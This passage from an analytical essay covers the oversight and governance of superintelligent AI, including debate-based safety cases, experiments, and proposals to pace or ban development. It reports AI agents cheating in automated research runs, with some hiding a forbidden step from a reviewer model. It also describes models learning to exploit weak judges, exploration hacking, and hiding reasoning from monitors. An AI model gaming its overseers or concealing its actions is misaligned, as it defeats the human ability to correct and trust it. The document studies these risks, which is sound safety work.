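Smaller steps are easier, but more of them have to succeed. Even with no gap, the Guard would fail about 15% of the time, so a long chain does badly. If the total gap doubles to 800 points, the best chain has four steps and succeeds only 17% of the time. Without the starting advantage, one step across 400 points succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time, so the chain is worse than checking the strongest model directly.

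The calculation assumes that the 300-point advantage holds at every level, including levels where nobody has tested a model. It also assumes that the steps are independent. If the two 64% steps always failed together, the chain would succeed 64% of the time, and if they never failed together, only 28%. The formula gives the chance that a chain works, but it can't show whether a particular chain has worked, because a model that fooled its overseer would look the same as one that passed honestly.

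Developers would also have to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues point out that if each new generation of models brings another chance of permanently losing control, the chances compound. With a 10% risk per generation, a developer would more likely than not have lost control by the seventh.

### A safety case built on debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has worked out what someone would have to prove to rely on debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. They sketch an argument that the agent won't try to cause serious harm, though the argument also relies on containment.

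The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. Another copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays that well gives wrong answers only rarely.
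3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

To support the first claim, developers need to know that the agent isn't holding back during training. The agent might never try a certain strong argument, so that training never rewards that argument and people never learn of it. Buhl and colleagues call this "exploration hacking" and want a guarantee against it, but nobody yet knows how to provide one.

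The second claim needs three more things that nobody has established. One is a defence against "obfuscated arguments", long arguments that contain a flaw neither debater can find in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater could use one to force a draw. The institute hoped to make this a losing strategy with a new form of debate, in which one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. But it requires stable answers, meaning that small changes in those estimates don't change the conclusion. When an answer isn't stable, the system gives none, which is safe but not very useful.

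The remaining requirement is good human judgement. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but the agent can learn to exploit a bias that many judges share. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts of the case. They also plan to use a model that imitates human judges, so developers would have to show that the model imitates them accurately and isn't cooperating with the agent.

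The fourth claim depends on whether the agent takes fewer bad actions than sabotage requires. If an agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and 0.5% of them are bad, it takes ten bad actions on average. The company is fairly safe if undetected sabotage requires 40 coordinated bad actions, but the case fails if it requires only five. Buhl and colleagues sensibly assume the worst about every error, but a more capable agent would probably need fewer bad actions to do the same damage. The argument doesn't work at all where a single action could be catastrophic, as with direct control of a power grid.

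They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they assume throughout that the system is not *extremely* superhuman. According to Feakins and colleagues, none of the alignment safety case research they list, including this sketch, has had formal peer review. The sketch is still useful because it breaks a vague hope into premises that researchers can test separately.

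### What debate achieved in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in all, on whether debate helps human judges. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar subject, such as "mirror life", then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken view of the subject.

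Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it. Debate therefore seems to protect people from a persuasive adviser better than questioning the adviser does. But about 42% of judges were still wrong after the debate, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

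Combining judges helped people more, with a weighted vote raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question could make the result worse. In panels of similar judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave way more often than a lone judge with the wrong one, while in diverse panels the lone judge with the wrong answer gave way more often.

Debate had mixed results when weaker AI models were the judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. These results matter for chains of overseers because AI models do most of the judging in them.

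Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the weaker model judging whether the stronger one's answer was correct. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may provide most of the benefit.

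Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, though, greater capability makes one condition easier to meet and the other harder. A superintelligent critic would spot more mistakes than a human judge, but the judge might be unable to check its criticisms.

Debate also has to work during training, when a model has thousands of chances to learn a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the model to act as a critic, which received more reward if the judge rejected the solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy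 was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

The gain in accuracy is small, but the judge's continued reliability is encouraging because, on questions without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop there. However, the method worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early trials, its criticisms grew longer and it won nearly every time because the judge was swayed by length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but also kept the critic from making a detailed case. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers could find this weakness because length is easy to see and they had the right answers. People judging a superintelligence might not have the right answers, and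 the weaknesses it exploits might be harder to see.

### Automated alignment researchers

Buhl and colleagues imagined their agent doing alignment research, among other things. If models did that research well, people might not have to work out alone how to oversee much stronger systems. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which describes a test of part of this idea.

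Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one of ten known failures in small open models, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours. The researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents to check whether a method worked more widely.

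The top automated method improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Together they covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method did better than theirs on all seven. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic.

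That comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers, so a developer might reasonably prefer 150 cheap attempts to one expensive idea. Starting the agents from human ideas also didn't improve their results.

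Chen and colleagues also found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) and excluded those runs. Any undetected cheating is not in that count. Some agents built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer that approved their code. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it was as capable as the agents it oversaw.

The study deliberately left out problems that people find hard to judge, including scalable oversight. Its first version, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later wording, "well-characterized", is narrower and more accurate. People can reject a bad method without understanding it when the failure has good benchmarks, but nobody has a benchmark for whether a superintelligence is secretly pursuing its own goals.

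In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem similar to that of people overseeing a more capable system. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. This could speed up work on oversight considerably. But before relying on a new method, people would still have to decide whether it works on models whose answers they can't check, and their advice on that would come from models they don't yet know they can trust.

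### Does accountability need comparable minds?

Institutions face the same problem as individual judges. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume, usually without stating it, that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. He considers a superintelligence with limited official powers, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. His argument about accountability also applies to a model inside a company, even though it holds no public office, because the company's board and regulators still have to judge the model's work.

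On one account, an institution is accountable when outsiders can see what it does, demand reasons, and impose consequences. A central bank, for example, publishes minutes, its governor answers legislators' questions, and politicians can eventually replace the governor. One check can make up for a weakness in another. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still ask their own economists whether inflation is under control.

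Rost argues that a very large gap in ability would weaken all three checks at the same time. Legislators who can't follow the system's reasoning also can't tell whether its explanations are honest or whether it deserves a penalty. This is a serious problem for safety frameworks, which often present several layers of review as if they were independent. An internal risk team, an outside auditor and a regulator may all approve a model because none of them understands it.

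Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a program called COMPAS to help assess defendants, although its maker kept the method secret. The program was a fairly simple statistical model, and people could have understood it if the maker had disclosed it. Better tools for reading a model's internal workings might likewise reveal hidden reasoning, but they can't guarantee that a person could follow a superintelligence's reasoning. Rost accepts that his conclusion would change substantially if the only problem were that the reasoning was hidden, and nobody knows yet whether it would be.

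A good reply to Rost is that accountability can't require people to understand everything. Patients, voters and company directors rarely follow an expert's reasoning in full. They look at the expert's track record, ask a rival expert, and limit what any one expert can do. These arrangements work tolerably well even when the gap in knowledge is quite large.

### Track records, rivals and limits on power

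Track records would help people judge some of a superintelligence's work. If it designed medicines, doctors could count how many patients recovered in properly run trials, even if no one understood the chemistry. Track records are much less useful for rare disasters and for plans that take decades to show results. Rost adds that a superintelligence could foresee how people would measure its performance and influence the measurements.

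A good record is also weaker evidence about an agent that may be behaving well for strategic reasons. A surgeon who has completed 500 operations honestly has little to gain by betraying the next patient. A misaligned model, however, could benefit greatly from behaving well until people gave it more power because of its good record.

Rival AI systems can help people with oversight when the systems make different mistakes. Three copies of one model may all miss the same dangerous plan. Rost accepts that several superintelligences with different goals could check one another, and thinks this might solve some of the problems he describes. If people blocked any action the systems disagreed about, they wouldn't need to know which system was right. But the systems might cooperate against their overseers, who would see only that the systems agreed. Hundreds of much weaker agents cooperated against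 their overseers in July, when they joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Limits on power are the strongest part of the reply. An inspector doesn't need to understand a model to confirm that its data centre has no outside connection. The limits would have to be physical or technical, because a superintelligence might get around rules that depend on its cooperation. Rost's historical example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days, but he lived among people who expected him to leave office and could punish him if he stayed.

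Even an isolated system must produce output to be useful, and a superintelligence might persuade or mislead people through its answers alone. Its successes would also make the limits on it harder to maintain. Rost expects authorities to hand over more tasks because the system does them well, to let it exceed its powers in a crisis, and to struggle to say where one task ends and another begins. Companies already have similar reasons to give a capable agent more permissions.

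Limits on a superintelligence could make it safer to use for a narrow task, if people set them before building it and kept them however well it performed. Most institutions have shown less restraint than that with far less useful technology, which is one reason some people want to prohibit such systems altogether.

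## Should superintelligence be managed, slowed or prohibited?

Nobody can yet show that people could control a superintelligence. Some developers want to keep building stronger models and add safeguards as they go. Others want to slow down until safety research catches up, and a growing movement wants to forbid superintelligence until someone shows it is safe. Another proposal relies on rival states threatening to sabotage each other's most ambitious projects. The Trump administration opposes any slowdown.

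### Managing the risk in steps

The case for management is that people learn to make a technology safe by building and using it. A developer can't test a monitor on a model that doesn't exist, and each generation of models shows how the next might fail. Safety frameworks already work this way within a company.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers deployed their systems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also supported such an agency. The comparison with nuclear inspection is imperfect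 because IAEA inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and impossible to copy. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them, so AI inspectors would have to track chips instead, or watch developers at work.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards supporting a slowdown. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it. In November it proposed that the first limit on stronger systems depend on whether developers can still monitor them. Managing superintelligence requires a stopping rule like this, because otherwise the plan is to continue development whatever the evidence shows.

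Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Dangerous work would then continue with official approval, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Dario Amodei answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the probability of disaster depends on how carefully people train models, look inside them and restrain them, and he believes that good choices can make it very small. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei is right about much of the risk from today's models, but the experiments on scalable oversight give little reason to extend his confidence to superintelligence.

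Managing superintelligence also requires institutions that can react in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that political institutions move very slowly, while in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If lawmaking can't speed up, the remaining option is to slow AI development.

### Slowing the frontier

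On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but did not ask for an immediate one. The request was modest but important, because a government that decides to slow AI in an emergency will need a way to check that companies have complied.

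Companies find it hard to slow down on their own because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would both prefer a slower and safer race. Each still does better by continuing, because it can take the other's customers if the other slows down and avoids falling behind if the other doesn't, so both continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the industry "may have to pace" development so that society has time to prepare for new capabilities. Such statements do not change either developer's incentives, but a law that bound both of them would.

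Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Because today's models can deceive and cheat, he thinks researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

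Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He acknowledged that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

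In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei turns the plan into principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks at the start of training, at the start of internal use and at release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that developers could not pass without corresponding improvements in safety, though Amodei suggests no values for them.

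The most novel principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days, a difference Reuters pointed out, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

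The length of the wait matters more as development speeds up. This table shows how many generations of models a developer could build in a year if it stopped work on new models during each wait. The building times are invented.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four model generations a year, even if AI could build a new model instantly. The 14-day wait would allow 26. Neither limits how much more capable each generation can be, and a developer could keep working with its older models during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, says that even the longer periods are "too fast" and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that the wait alone wouldn't prevent this.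 Preventing it would depend on the capability thresholds, the least developed part of the plan.

Other critics question Amodei's credibility. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says Anthropic's lobbyists have backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

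Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. He now opposes federal rules that would stop states from going further in most areas, and has promised to make his principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. As Bullock suggests, somebody should write the strong bill that the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a fair test.

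### Prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed it within weeks, including five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the political left and right. The ban would not apply to today's AI products. The statement does not explain who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how a government would enforce the ban.

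In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that misaligned AI could cause human extinction. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, that developers are not on track to find out in time, and that people could not recover from a failure. If so, no regulator could make the work safe, because the regulator wouldn't know how either.

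Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition with as many other countries as possible. It would sort new training runs by the number of computing operations they use:

- Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

The upper limit is one hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law begins to apply. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models for safe purposes, but companies could not train new ones above the limit. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one is today. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after four years a run at the limit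 would achieve as much as a run 81 times larger does now.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of the halt. It could last for decades, during which the world would go without useful AI. The United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. They also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

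Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States in September 2026. According to their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements with the same aims. Some employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It will lapse with the current Congress in January unless it passes first.

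The bill's definitions would cause trouble even in a sympathetic Congress. Its summary defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That threshold is much lower than far exceeding the best humans, and prosecutors could argue that existing models meet it. The bill also bans "precursor" abilities, including deceiving humans and helping to design chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). METR has caught agents deceiving people, and Anthropic has reported that one of its models, without safeguards, can help well-resourced attackers. The bill's wording might therefore outlaw many models already on sale, although Casar says it would not pause all AI.

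Drawing the line well below superintelligence still makes sense, because a developer can discover that it has crossed the line only after building the forbidden system. A better bill would keep the wide margin but define it with tests that a company could run before and during training.

### Deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, assume that states will not trust each other enough for a treaty. They argue that a state would have reason to fear a rival close to superintelligence, whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it, and would therefore try to sabotage the project. It might start by hacking the training run and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. If every state expects this, none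 should try to race ahead. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their strategy also includes measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and investment in domestic chip production.

Under nuclear deterrence, states mostly threaten to respond to something everyone can see, such as a missile launch. A state deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project would have to act on a forecast. It could start a war over an ordinary model by attacking too early, or wait until an attack would no longer help. A state that expected sabotage could also hide its computers or spread them out. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that large data centres are hard to hide and that limited cyberattacks would come before bombs. They recommend that states tell each other in advance what would provoke a response, and build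 data centres away from cities.

Deterrence is more convincing as support for an agreement than as a substitute for one. Deterrence alone would not stop a project that rivals knew about but wrongly considered safe. Under an agreement, inspections would give states a shared basis for deciding whether a project was dangerous, and the threat of sabotage would discourage cheating. Under MIRI's draft, the coalition would likewise disrupt forbidden projects if other pressure failed.

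### The case against slowing down

President Trump told reporters and diplomats during the September UN meetings that whoever wins AI "wins", and that the United States leads China "by a lot". He opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. His argument is strong against a halt that binds only American companies. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

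But Trump's claim that the lead is large weakens his case against slowing down, because a country that is far ahead can delay longer without losing its lead. The six-week postponement of Anthropic's next model would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, and less of a larger one. His case also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and its rival has the same reason not to build it. Sanders makes a similar point when he compares AI to nuclear arms control, which Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their rivalry.

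China has not embraced slowing down either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" and that the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, accused him of trying to shut China out of AI governance. Amodei's own position left him open to this criticism. He wants China to cooperate on safety but also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express explains in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those restrictions may be necessary to keep a lead that makes slowing down feasible, but they also make China less likely to agree to it. The two governments set up a hotline for AI incidents in September, which could help prevent a misunderstanding but does not limit either country's AI development.

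Others oppose slowing because they doubt superintelligence is near. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents than restrict who can build AI, partly because such restrictions concentrate power. Their objection is strong against MIRI's agreement, which would stop ordinary commercial training immediately, but much weaker against the Statement on Superintelligence, because a ban on something decades away would disrupt very little today.

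### What the disagreement depends on

**How soon superintelligence could come.** Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and they think superintelligence could follow within months or a few years. Amodei thinks progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026. If the early dates are right, even existing laws may come too late, since the first audits under the Illinois law aren't due until 2028. If superintelligence is 30 years away, governments have time to improve their rules after each failure, and the case for management is much stronger. Slow adoption by businesses, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, doesn't settle how soon superintelligence could come, because an AI company can use its own models for research long before most hospitals or banks adopt them.

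Amodei treats the Hugging Face breach as a warning that came in time, and the industry did respond to it. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems from which people couldn't recover. Both could be right, because developers can learn a lot about small failures without discovering the one that matters most. Warnings may also become harder to see if later models, like Astra, leave incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning.

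MIRI's plan would verify a halt by tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers' tips. The plan would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would reach the threshold of 10²² operations in a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone cheating would therefore need many such groups working together, which would be slower and easier to detect.

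The restrictions on research are the weak point. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find a new algorithm, which may fit on a few pages. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would have been technically sufficient in late 2025 but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. Capability thresholds track the danger more closely, but checking them requires access to the models, which China and the United States would both be reluctant to give a rival.

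The difficulty of verifying a halt casts doubt on whether it would work, but not on whether it would be good if it did. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and thezvi reasonably asks whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every country. If he would, he and the prohibitionists disagree mainly about politics; otherwise, they disagree about the risk itself.

Approaches to advanced AI differ over who has to prove that it is safe or dangerous. The Statement on Superintelligence would require developers to show that their work is safe before they begin. Under Amodei's principles, a regulator could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, so its decisions would depend heavily on who had to produce the evidence. Under the Trump administration's approach, critics would have to show that the danger was great enough to justify losing ground to China.

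A rough calculation shows why people reach different conclusions. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay is justified if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, and a 20-year halt if it lowers that chance by more than 7.5 points. By this calculation, someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks the halt would remove nearly all of it should support the halt, while a 2% risk is too low to justify the halt but could justify a delay of a year or two. The case for delay is much stronger if the calculation includes the future generations that extinction would prevent.

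Nobody can measure these probabilities well, so the decision will often go against whoever has the burden of proof. Developers should have that burden because they have the models, the training records and the staff who could produce the evidence, while the people who would bear most of the risk have none of these.
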